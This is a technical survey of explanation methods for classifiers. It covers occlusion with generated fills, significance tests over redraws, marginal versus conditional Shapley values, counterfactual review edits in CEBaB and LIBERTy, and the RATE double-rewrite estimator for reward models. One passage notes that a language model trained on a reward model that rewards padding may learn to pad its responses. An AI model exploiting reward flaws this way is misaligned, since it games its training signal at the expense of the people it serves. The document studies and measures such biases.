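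Kim and colleagues average over BERT's vocabulary of more than 30,000 words and word fragments, skipping those with a probability below 0.00001. In 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when the padding symbol replaced them. Words labelled positive were also more often among the ten highest-scoring words in a sentence. But these checks compare the scores with human judgements of sentiment, and the classifiers labelled only 73% to 86% of the test sentences correctly. If a classifier really did react to commas, a faithful method would do badly on these checks.

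Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, explain how deletion can distort scores in one direction. If a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" changes the prediction, while deleting words from a negative review changes nothing. Both results reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar.

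Harbecke and Alt give the example of the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deletion gave "forced" little importance, but redrawing it gave a high score. In 100 draws, BERT proposed "familiar" nine times, "warm" four times, "cold" three times and "beautiful" twice. With "familiar" or "cold", the classifier remained almost certain that the review was negative. With "warm" or "beautiful", the probability of "negative" fell below 0.001. The score is therefore an average of very different outcomes, and they propose reporting the standard deviation as well. Part of the score for "forced" comes from the positive meaning of words that replaced it, so a redraw doesn't measure the absence of a word.

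Deleting and redrawing produce considerably different scores. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60 when the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for grammar. The low figure for grammar is unsurprising, since deletion often creates the kind of error the classifier is supposed to detect.

### How the generator's errors enter the attribution

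A generator only approximates the true conditional distribution. If P is the true distribution of the hidden part and Q is the generator's, then for a score measured as a difference in outputs,

estimated score − correct score = E_P[f] − E_Q[f]

where E is the average output of the classifier f over the fills. More draws reduce the random error, which can be large with only ten. If half the fills give an output of 0 and half give 1, the standard error is 0.16. The difference between P and Q remains however many draws the tester makes.

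An unrealistic fill can make an irrelevant region look important. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) reports an example using a photograph of an airship. Replacing the airship with generated sky lowered the probability of "airship" from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing an arbitrary piece of sky lowered it to 0.811, because the generative network had filled the gap badly. The fault was visible in the altered image, so testers should save the altered images and inspect those that produced the highest scores.

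The opposite error occurs when the generator restores what the tester has hidden. If it redraws a dog's nose, the classifier's output hardly changes and the nose seems unimportant. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, try to prevent this with knockoffs, artificial features that have the same correlations as the originals but resemble them as little as possible. They rate a fill highly if it looks unlike the original image and the classifier still gives the correct class a high probability. On handwritten digits, knockoffs gave the best compromise between these two goals, but only with a small generator, because a larger one overfitted its training data.

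A realistic fill can also introduce an object of another class, making the classifier confident in that class. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, discuss this problem for fills generated by a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Averaging over several fills might help, but each additional fill requires more computation.

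Blücher and colleagues compared the diffusion model with four simpler fills by replacing random image regions and measuring how much probability the original class kept. The choice of fill caused more variation in this measure (0.188) than the number of regions (0.074), the classifier (0.055) or the shape of the regions (0.037). Fills did not always need to look realistic, since one version of ResNet-50, whose training included elaborately altered images, still recognised photographs confidently when plain average-coloured patches covered much of them. One weakness of the measure is that a generator could also score well by restoring the hidden object.

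*Auditing Sybil* (2026) uses generated fills in medical imaging to examine a model that predicts lung cancer risk. Its generator starts from the masked image and restores the missing content. If a generator in such an audit restored a masked tumour, the tumour would appear to have no influence on the predicted risk.

### Turning redraws into a significance test

Repeated redraws can also show whether an output is unusual. The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks whether a column in a data set carries information about an outcome that the other columns lack. Its null hypothesis is that the column and the outcome are independent given the other columns. If so, a column redrawn from its conditional distribution should be related to the outcome just as the real one is. The analyst measures the relationship with the real column and with many redrawn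 ones, and rejects the null hypothesis if the real result is extreme.

Burns and colleagues point out that putting a classifier's output in place of the outcome doesn't work. The classifier calculates its output from the inputs, so in a neural network any change to a feature alters the output at least slightly, and the null hypothesis is always false. They use a different one: the actual output is no higher than one would expect if the feature were a random redraw. With K redraws, the p-value is

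p = (1 + number of redraws with an output at least as high as the actual one) / (K + 1)

If none of 100 redraws reaches the actual output, p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

If a photograph has 100 patches and none matters, testing each at the 0.05 level yields about five false positives. Burns and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/N, and reports that feature and all those before it. Suppose α is 0.2 and five patches have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. The limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the procedure reports the first three patches.

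Reporting just one patch out of 100 at α = 0.2 requires a p-value of at most 0.002 for that patch, which takes at least 499 redraws. Testing all 100 patches this way takes about 50,000 queries and as many generated fills.

A cheaper version uses one redraw per feature and records z, the actual output minus the redrawn one. If a feature doesn't matter, z is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The test reports every feature with z of at least z*, where z* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

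(1 + number of z ≤ −z*) / (number of z ≥ z*) ≤ α

With α = 0.2, the test needs at least five large positive differences to identify any patch as important, so it can never do so in a single photograph with four patches. Burns and colleagues pooled 222 hand-drawn patches from 50 photographs, and the test identified 72 as important. Pooling weakens the guarantee. For independent photographs with up to N patches each, the proven limit on the false discovery rate is Nα, which is 0.8 with four patches per photograph.

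In simulations with known answers, both tests did better than these limits suggest. At α = 0.2, the highest false discovery rate was 0.212. The tests found between 60% and 98% of the important features for neural networks, but almost none in a model with sharp thresholds and correlated features. In the simulations, the redraws came from the exact distribution that produced the unimportant values, which is unknown for photographs. When Burns and colleagues moved automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each direction, the average overlap between the sets of reported patches was only 0.75.

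A rejection shows that the output is unusually high compared with the outputs for this generator's fills. The test also selected the badly filled piece of sky. A rejection does not show that the effect is large, because the p-value is as small as it can be even if the actual output is 0.970 and every redraw gives 0.969.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the classifier ignores the feature. Suppose a lender's classifier uses only debt, and an applicant's debt is typical of people like her. About half the redraws will give a higher output, so the test result for her debt won't be significant. In the duplicated-input case, every redraw of x₁ returns its original value, so p = 1 for the only entry the classifier uses.

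Burns and colleagues interpret one such result too strongly. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME selected the left one, while their test selected the right one. Replacing the right impala sharply lowered the probability of "impala", while replacing the left one hardly changed it. They suggest that LIME had identified a feature the model did not use. But the left impala might still affect the output when the right one is hidden, which replacing one animal at a time cannot test.

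### Whether to draw from the marginal or the conditional distribution

All these generators are designed to produce replacements that match the surroundings, and researchers disagree about whether a test should use such replacements. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of removing a feature that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If the classifier's output is the probability of a class given the whole input, the output with some features missing should be the probability given the rest. That probability is the average of the classifier's output over the possible values of the missing features, weighted by how likely those values are given the known features.

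In the duplicated-input case, the classifier refuses everyone with x₂ = 1, so the probability of refusal given x₂ = 1 is 1. Conditional draws give this answer, but marginal draws give 0.5. Covert and colleagues are right that 0.5 is not the conditional probability of refusal, but this does not mean that an attribution should be based on conditional probabilities.

Janzing and colleagues reject that step. A tester who enters a value on a form is setting an input, which differs from observing that an applicant has that value. Setting x₂ to 1 does not affect x₁, so x₁ should still be drawn from its marginal distribution. Changing x₂ cannot alter this classifier's output, yet conditional Shapley values, unlike marginal ones, give x₂ half the credit. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the marginal version as a hard intervention, and note that the two versions agree only when the features are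 independent.

Averages over marginal draws depend on the classifier's output for (0,1), a combination that never occurs. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) criticises averaging over such combinations and trains a neural network to estimate the conditional average without generating fills. Its curves closely matched the average observed outcomes. This is good evidence that the curves describe the data, but a classifier may ignore a column that predicts outcomes.

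The table gives the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ for four classifiers that make the same decision for every real applicant. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the values are for an applicant with both equal to 1.

| Classifier | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ only | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

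Conditional draws use only inputs that occur, so they cannot distinguish the four classifiers. That seems reasonable if the two entries will always match, because the differences between the classifiers then never affect anyone. But if a clerk once enters a missed payment in one place and forgets the other, the classifiers will disagree about that applicant. An auditor who wants to know which entry could cause a wrongful refusal needs marginal draws, or simply the output for (0,1).

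Chen and colleagues recommend marginal draws for explaining the model and conditional draws for explaining the data. The example mostly supports them, although conditional attributions still describe the classifier's output. If a classifier ignored both entries, both would get zero attribution, even if missed payments predicted default perfectly. Researchers therefore need an accurate model to learn about the data this way.

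A patch from another photograph rarely fits its new surroundings, and the classifier may respond to the mismatch. Even a tester who wants to explain only the model therefore has a practical reason to use a generator that matches the surroundings. *Auditing Sybil* defines its Shapley values with marginal draws but fills in images with a generator.

When features duplicate each other, the tester can also redraw them together. If both entries come from the same randomly chosen record, the average output is 0.5, and the pair gets a score of 0.5 for all four classifiers. The tester then knows that the information matters, but not which entry each classifier gets it from.

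## Counterfactual editing: restaurant reviews rewritten to change one aspect

A reviewer may express an opinion of a restaurant's service through one adjective, a story about a spilled drink or a remark about the tip. Because the opinion has no fixed place in the text where a tester could delete or resample it, somebody has to rewrite the review to test the opinion's influence on the classifier.

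Social scientists used this design long before anyone applied it to text classifiers. To look for discrimination, they send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, chosen to suggest a particular sex or ethnic group, and count the invitations to interview. An employer might notice two otherwise identical applications, so researchers often send the two versions to different employers and compare averages. A classifier normally treats each query separately, so a tester can submit both versions and get a result for every pair. In both settings, an edit can change more than the intended attribute, as when a name also suggests the applicant's age or social class.

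### Concept effects for one text and on average

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define what such a pair of texts should measure. Suppose a diner writes a review x after a visit u, and the concept C (say, the quality of the service) has the value c. The individual concept effect of changing c to c′ is

individual effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

where f is the classifier's output and E is the mean. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to c′ instead of merely observing it. The condition U = u keeps everything else about the diner and the visit the same. The formula therefore compares the real review with the one that the same diner would have written if only the service had been different.

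Nobody can observe that second review, so the tester uses an edited text in its place:

estimated individual effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

The average concept effect is the mean of these differences over many pairs with the same change. If the classifier returns a probability for each star rating from one to five, each effect is a list of five differences that add up to zero.

### 2,299 reviews and their edited versions

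To get such pairs, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable and paid crowd workers to rewrite them. Each rewrite made one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and kept the rest of the visit the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The data set, also called CEBaB, contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars.

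In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value, but the edits may also have changed other things. In one pair, the ambiance is supposed to go from negative to unmentioned. The text changes from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the rating rises from one star to five. The edit reversed the diner's opinion of the whole visit, so the higher rating is almost no evidence of the effect of ambiance.

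Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT to predict the star rating. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, both in the workers' ratings and in BERT's predictions.

| Aspect | Workers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects are in the same order in both. But the effect of service was about 45% larger for BERT than for the human raters. Part of that gap may come from the choice of reviews, because the workers' column covers the whole data set, including the training texts.

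The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the original value. Removing praise for the food lowered BERT's rating by 0.82 stars on average, while turning the praise into a complaint lowered it by 1.90. Occlusion effects depend on the reference value in the same way.

### Six methods and a matched review

Writing edits by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed methods that estimate concept effects without them. Abraham and colleagues used their edited pairs to check six of these methods and a simple baseline.

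| Method | How it estimates the effect of an aspect | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | Difference between the average outputs for reviews with each value of the aspect | Outputs |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the output from the four aspects, then changes one aspect in that model | Outputs |
| TCAV | Derivative of the output along an internal direction that separates reviews by the aspect | Weights |
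| ConceptSHAP | Shapley value of the aspect, calculated from internal representations | Weights |
| INLP | Change in output after removing the aspect from the internal representation | Weights |
| CausaLM | Change in output after retraining the language model to "forget" the aspect | Training process |
| Matching (the baseline) | Difference in output between the review and another real review with the desired aspects | Outputs |

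*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) explains why one might alter a model's internal representation instead of the text. Its example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. Articles about a controversial politician also tend to contain strong adjectives, so a correlation between the politician's name and the output doesn't show whether the classifier uses the name or the adjectives. Rewriting the article to be about another politician would help, but in 2021 Feder and colleagues considered generating a text that differed in only one concept intractable in most cases. They therefore trained a second copy of the language model to lose information about one concept and keep information about a correlated one.

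Restaurant reviews have the same problem. Suppose a classifier adds two stars for good food and one for good service, and that 80% of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 20% of those that criticise the food. CONEXP would estimate the effect of food as 2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 2.6 stars. Comparing only reviews with the same opinion of the service gives the correct answer, 2 stars.

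Matching makes this kind of comparison for one review at a time. To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, the tester looks for a real review that praises the food, the decor and the service and doesn't mention noise. The match might be about pizza and written in a different style, so the estimate for a single review can be poor even if such differences cancel out on average.

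Abraham and colleagues measured the distance between each estimated effect and the effect of the human edit in three ways. Each effect is a list of changes in the class probabilities. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists and runs from 0 (the same) to 2 (opposite). Euclidean distance measures how far apart the lists are, and the norm difference compares only their sizes. For example, an edit might change the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. An estimate of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 has the right direction but is too small, so its cosine distance is 0 and its Euclidean distance and norm difference are both 0.42. If the estimate is instead 0.5, 0 and −0.5, only its direction is wrong, so the cosine distance is 2, the Euclidean distance is 1.41 and the norm difference is 0.

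The matching baseline did best overall. INLP tied with it on direction, and S-Learner was the only other method to reach the best result on any of the three distances. This is encouraging for outside testers, because matching did at least as well as methods that need the classifier's weights, while using only its outputs and labelled reviews.

However, the methods had different information. Matching and S-Learner used both the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM had neither, so they could not produce different estimates for a change to good food and a change to bad food. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect. The comparison therefore shows which method worked best for this task, but is weaker evidence about how well the internal methods would work with the missing information.

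### When a language model writes the edits

By 2023, language models had become good enough to do the rewriting. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the others fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews from CEBaB. The tests covered five sentiment classifiers and all 24 possible changes, six for each aspect.

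Generated edits had about half the error of matching. Averaged over the three distances and five classifiers, the error was 0.28 for T5, 0.30 for ChatGPT with three examples in its prompt, and 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples. The original study's matching baseline had an error of 0.58, and choosing a random review with the desired value of the changed aspect gave an error of 0.66.

Gat and colleagues also improved matching by training a language model to represent a review similarly to ChatGPT's correct edits of it and differently from edits that changed the wrong aspect. This lowered the matching error to 0.52, and averaging over ten matches instead of using one lowered it to 0.46. Averaging over ten generated edits also helped. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit, which matters when explaining thousands of decisions. However, its accuracy depends on the available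 texts. The trained matcher's error fell to 0.09 when the candidates included the human-written edits.

Gat and colleagues propose order-faithfulness as a minimum standard. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger average effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while any method that uses only correlations can fail when there is a hidden common cause. The proof assumes that the classifier's average output is the same for the approximate texts as for the true counterfactuals. Whether a language model's edits satisfy this assumption must be tested, and even the human edits in CEBaB are guesses at what the diners would have written.

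### CVs generated from known equations

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid these guesses in *LIBERTy* by generating the texts themselves. They write equations that determine the values of the concepts, and GPT-4o turns those values into a text. The benchmark has three data sets, in which the classifier predicts violence from interviews with nurses about their work, a disease from posts about symptoms, and the quality of a job applicant from a personal statement.

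Education in the job data set depends on race, age group and gender, which the equations represent as numbers:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

The noise is a random number for each applicant. Take a woman with race = 1 (Hispanic), age = 1 (33 to 44 years), gender = 0 and noise = 0.5. The sum is 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to 1 and keeping the noise gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience depends on age and education:

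experience = round(0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise)

If the noise here is also 0.5, the extra education raises the sum from 1.3 to 1.6 and moves experience from the 6–10 year band to the 11–25 year band. GPT-4o then writes a new statement for a man with a master's degree and more experience. Toker and colleagues keep the random numbers, the outline of the statement and the applicant's invented personal details the same, and set GPT-4o to always choose its most probable next word.

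The classifier's response to this new statement is the total effect of gender, because the text also includes the changes that result from changing gender. Education and experience are mediators in this example, meaning that gender influences them and they influence the result. The direct effect is the response to a statement in which only gender differs, so the applicant keeps her bachelor's degree and her 6 to 10 years of experience. A paired name test is meant to measure the direct effect.

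The two effects can lead to opposite conclusions. In the equations, an applicant's quality depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates, but not on gender. Suppose the woman has no certificates or volunteering, and the new statement doesn't change that. Her quality is

quality = round(0.3 × (education + experience + volunteering + certificates) + noise)

With noise of 0.4, the sum is 1.0 before the change and 1.6 after it, so the label changes from "potential hire" to "recommended". A classifier that followed this equation perfectly would show a total effect of gender for this applicant but no direct effect. The direct effect matters if she suspects that the classifier penalises women. Someone who wants to know whether the tool passes on unequal access to education needs the total effect and a causal model realistic enough to trust. Toker and colleagues don't claim that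 their model describes the real world.

Gat and colleagues show how to prompt a language model for either kind of edit. In their example, a bad cough can cause a sore throat. They instruct the model to leave the sore throat unchanged when measuring the cough's direct effect, but the sore throat may change too when they measure the total effect.

### Generated edits lose to matching

Toker and colleagues used the benchmark to test five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits for the editing method. Its prompt listed the mediators and the concepts to keep fixed, but did not include the equations.

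The benchmark reports two measures. The first, error, is the mean of CEBaB's three distances, so 0 is perfect. The second turns order-faithfulness into a score for individual texts. It takes two changes to the same text, such as more education and greater age, and subtracts the actual effects of one from those of the other, class by class. It does the same with the estimated effects, and the score is the share of classes where the two differences have the same sign. If the actual differences for three classes are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and the estimated ones are −0.1, −0.05 and 0.15, two of the three signs agree and the score is 0.67. Random signs would score about 0.5 on average.

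The table compares generated edits with the best matching method, averaged over the five classifiers.

| Data set | Edits: error | Matching: error | Edits: order | Matching: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Disease | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Job applicants | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

This reverses the ranking from CEBaB. The best matching method trains its own DeBERTa model to predict the label, then picks the three texts with the desired concept value whose representations in that model are most similar to the original text's. On CEBaB, a similar method that matched texts using a language model trained to predict the stars was no better than choosing at random.

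The advantage of matching also depends on which classifier is tested. Matching had an error of only 0.16 for DeBERTa, where the matcher was nearly a copy of the classifier. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for generated edits. On job applicants, however, generated edits had the lowest error for GPT-4o, 0.43 against 0.50.

Some of the low order scores need to be read cautiously. For Llama on the disease data, generated edits scored only 0.10, far below what random signs would give. This may be because two edits often left Llama's output unchanged. The estimated difference would then be zero, which agrees with neither a positive nor a negative sign.

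The choice of prompt had little influence. Toker and colleagues say their prompt performed best of the four compared, but they report a slightly lower error for another (0.54 versus 0.57). The comparison covered three classifiers on the job data, and both errors are far from the matching result.

### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's human-written edits. People and language models both make small changes to an existing text, so a language model can come close to the human version without showing how the text would differ if the concept had really changed. The success of T5 supports this, since it was trained on the same kind of human edits that served as the correct answers. In LIBERTy, by contrast, Gemini has to estimate how a different gender would have changed an applicant's education, while the texts available for matching come from the same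 equations as the correct answers.

That argument works well for the job data, but less well for the disease data, where the edits did worst. Five of the seven symptoms in the disease data don't influence any other symptom. Removing dizziness, for example, changes nothing else in the equations, so Gemini has no further changes to predict, and the direct and total effects are the same.

GPT-4o may explain more of the gap, because it writes a complete new text for each change, and that text can differ from the original in ways the equations don't specify. In one pair, Toker and colleagues changed a marketing specialist's background from low to medium socioeconomic status. The new statement also credits her with leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original does not mention. LIBERTy counts these additions as part of the correct answer, because GPT-4o's writing is part of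 the process that defines it, though an ordinary editor would regard them as off-target changes. GPT-4o also wrote the matched texts, whereas Gemini wrote the edits. Each benchmark may therefore favour texts that resemble its own reference texts.

LIBERTy's ranking is not a good reason for an auditor who suspects that a classifier penalises women to give up editing. The auditor wants the direct effect of gender, but LIBERTy would count an edit that leaves education unchanged as an error whenever its equations change education. Matching is more useful when the auditor wants the total effect and has many labelled texts from the process that produces the classifier's real inputs.

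LIBERTy's texts are also synthetic. In a check by 13 people, the texts conveyed 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the job data. A classifier can hardly respond to a concept that the text doesn't express. Toker and colleagues argue that a benchmark for explanations needs precise interventions, not a true model of the world, because faithfulness concerns only the classifier. They add that language models now write a growing share of real texts. The first argument justifies the invented equations, but it doesn't show that the same explanation method would perform best on texts written by people, and the CEBaB results are a reason to doubt that it would.

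### Race, gender and age in GPT-4o's judgments

The same pairs show how strongly each classifier responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The maximum score is 2, and a score of 0.2 means that a tenth of the probability has moved between classes. In the table for job applicants, the "equations" column gives each concept's effect on the applicant's true quality label.

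| Concept | Equations | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.417 |
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.208 |
| Age | 0.913 | 0.613 | 0.355 |
| Education | 1.357 | 1.297 | 0.679 |
| Work experience | 0.866 | 0.285 | 0.727 |

GPT-4o responded less to race, gender and age than DeBERTa did, although it was instructed to use demographic as well as professional information. Toker and colleagues believe this reflects deliberate choices in how GPT-4o was trained after it had learned to predict text.

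The scores don't establish that, because they are total effects. In the equations, race and gender affect an applicant's quality only through education, and GPT-4o's response to education was about half as large as DeBERTa's. A model that ignored race and gender but gave less weight to degrees would produce a similar pattern. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to change gender while keeping education and experience fixed, as in a paired name test.

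GPT-4o did respond to race in the workplace violence data, where its score of 0.724 was the highest of the five classifiers and above the 0.484 in the equations. This effect may also be indirect, because race influences which department a nurse works in, and GPT-4o responded strongly to department (1.203). Companies have changed their models and training since GPT-4o's release in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

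Llama's scores on the same data suggest another problem. They lie between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, from race to years in the job. Such different concepts are unlikely to affect Llama's output equally. Much of each score probably comes from the new wording in every generated text, and a tester can estimate that effect only by also rewriting texts without changing the concept.

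## Correcting for imperfect edits: reward models tested on texts rewritten twice

A language model that rewrites a letter in a calmer tone will often correct the spelling too. Because the rewriter makes the same kind of correction almost every time, this off-target change biases the estimate as well as adding noise, and averaging over many letters doesn't remove the bias. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) try to remove it by having the language model rewrite each text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which help to train chatbots.

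### Scores instead of classes

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. When developers use these scores to train a language model, the model writes responses and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for padding, the language model may learn to pad its responses.

A tester can treat a reward model much like a classifier. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the usual formula, the probability that response A is better than response B is

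1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. The difference in reward is therefore a log-odds. Scales vary between reward models, so Reber and colleagues standardise the effects before comparing models.

### One rewrite or two

One of their examples is a film review full of typos, which begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The tested attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They asked GPT-4o to change only this attribute. It began the new version with "Great to see", but it also corrected the typos. They then asked it to change the attribute back.

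| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel changes the reward by −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. Comparing the two rewrites instead gives an effect of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither contains typos.

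The original and the second rewrite both start with a vowel, so the gap of 2.0 between their rewards comes entirely from off-target changes. A tester can use this gap to check any rewriter. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to get a vowel, and the second rewrite kept the "ex". The three versions received rewards of −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so adding "ex" hardly affected the reward, although it altered the story.

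For the general formula, let R be the reward and Re(y, w) a rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w, where 1 means present and 0 absent. The estimated effect for one text is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

Both lines of the formula subtract the reward for the version without the attribute from the reward for the version with it. The mean of these differences over all texts estimates the average concept effect. The formula does not use the original's reward, so each text needs two rewrites and two queries to the reward model. Reber and colleagues paid about 60 dollars for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

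They compare this estimator with two simpler ones. The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its first rewrite. The naive estimator uses no rewrites and compares the mean rewards of texts with and without the attribute, as CONEXP did for restaurant reviews.

The single-rewrite estimator can give the right average by luck. Suppose half the reviews start with a vowel, the vowel has no effect, and the rewrite also corrects typos, which adds 2 to the reward. If every review has typos, the estimates are −2 for reviews that start with a vowel and +2 for the others, so the average is 0. If only the reviews that start with a vowel have typos, the estimates are −2 and 0, so the average is −1. The bias in the average depends on how the typos are distributed between the groups, but the estimate for any single review with typos is wrong by 2 in both cases.

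### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that off-target changes affect the reward additively, so correcting typos must change it by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. The two versions then have the same expected error, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

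A rewriter violates the first assumption if it adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a review positive and deletes them whenever it makes one negative. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but subtracts 1 for exclamation marks. Every positive version then scores 1 lower than its negative counterpart, so RATE reports an effect of −1 for positive sentiment, although the true effect is 0. A second rewrite cannot correct this because it makes the same error in reverse.

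The second assumption fails if a reward model notices sentiment only in tidy text. Suppose it gives these rewards:

| Sentiment | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 2 |
| Negative | 0 | 1 |

If all the originals have typos, the true effect of sentiment on their scores is 0. RATE compares two tidy versions and gives an estimate of 1. The single-rewrite estimator gives 0 − 1 = −1 for positive originals and 2 − 0 = 2 for negative ones. If half are positive, its average is 0.5, which is closer to the truth than RATE's estimate. RATE correctly measures the effect of sentiment on tidy reviews, but an auditor concerned about people who write badly would get the wrong result.

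Errors can also accumulate across rewrites. The first rewrite has passed through the language model once and the second twice, so if the model makes a text slightly more formal each time, the two will differ in formality. Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work in some situations. A tester still has to read a sample of the rewrites to judge whether the assumptions hold.

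Reading the rewritten texts can reveal other faults. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, so Reber and colleagues had to tell it explicitly not to. Some texts also had no clear value for the attribute. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the question asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues therefore used only data sets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

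### Planted typos and long film reviews

To test the estimator against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel. They varied the share of misspelled words and scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an openly available reward model. Starting with a vowel should have an effect near zero on the score, however many typos there are. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

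This was an easy test for RATE. GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, whichever way it changes the first letter, so the first assumption was nearly certain to hold. The experiment shows that rewriting twice removes this bias, but it does not show how often other off-target changes are this consistent.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The attribute was the length of a film review, which should have little effect on whether the classifier calls it positive. Reber and colleagues sorted the reviews into long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative ones. They then drew data sets of equal size in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. (They give the size as 9,374 reviews, but the group counts after dropping texts that were too long add up to about 9,148.)

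In the most extreme data set, every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimator therefore compared positive reviews with negative ones and gave a large estimate for the effect of length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation grew. RATE's estimate did not change with the correlation, as expected for a property of the classifier.

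A third test used helpfulness, an attribute that should affect a response's reward. When Reber and colleagues made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose while RATE's stayed nearly constant. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, so the test shows that RATE's estimate is stable but can't show that it is correct.

All the rewrites in these experiments came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer rewriter might make fewer off-target changes, but it could also make different ones in each direction. A tester who changes the rewriter should therefore repeat the planted-typo test.

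### Whether reward models prefer long answers

Developers often worry that reward models favour long answers. When Reber and colleagues applied both estimators to several leading reward models, the naive one gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations. NCSOFT's reward model was meant to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including its length bias. By RATE's estimate, it reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

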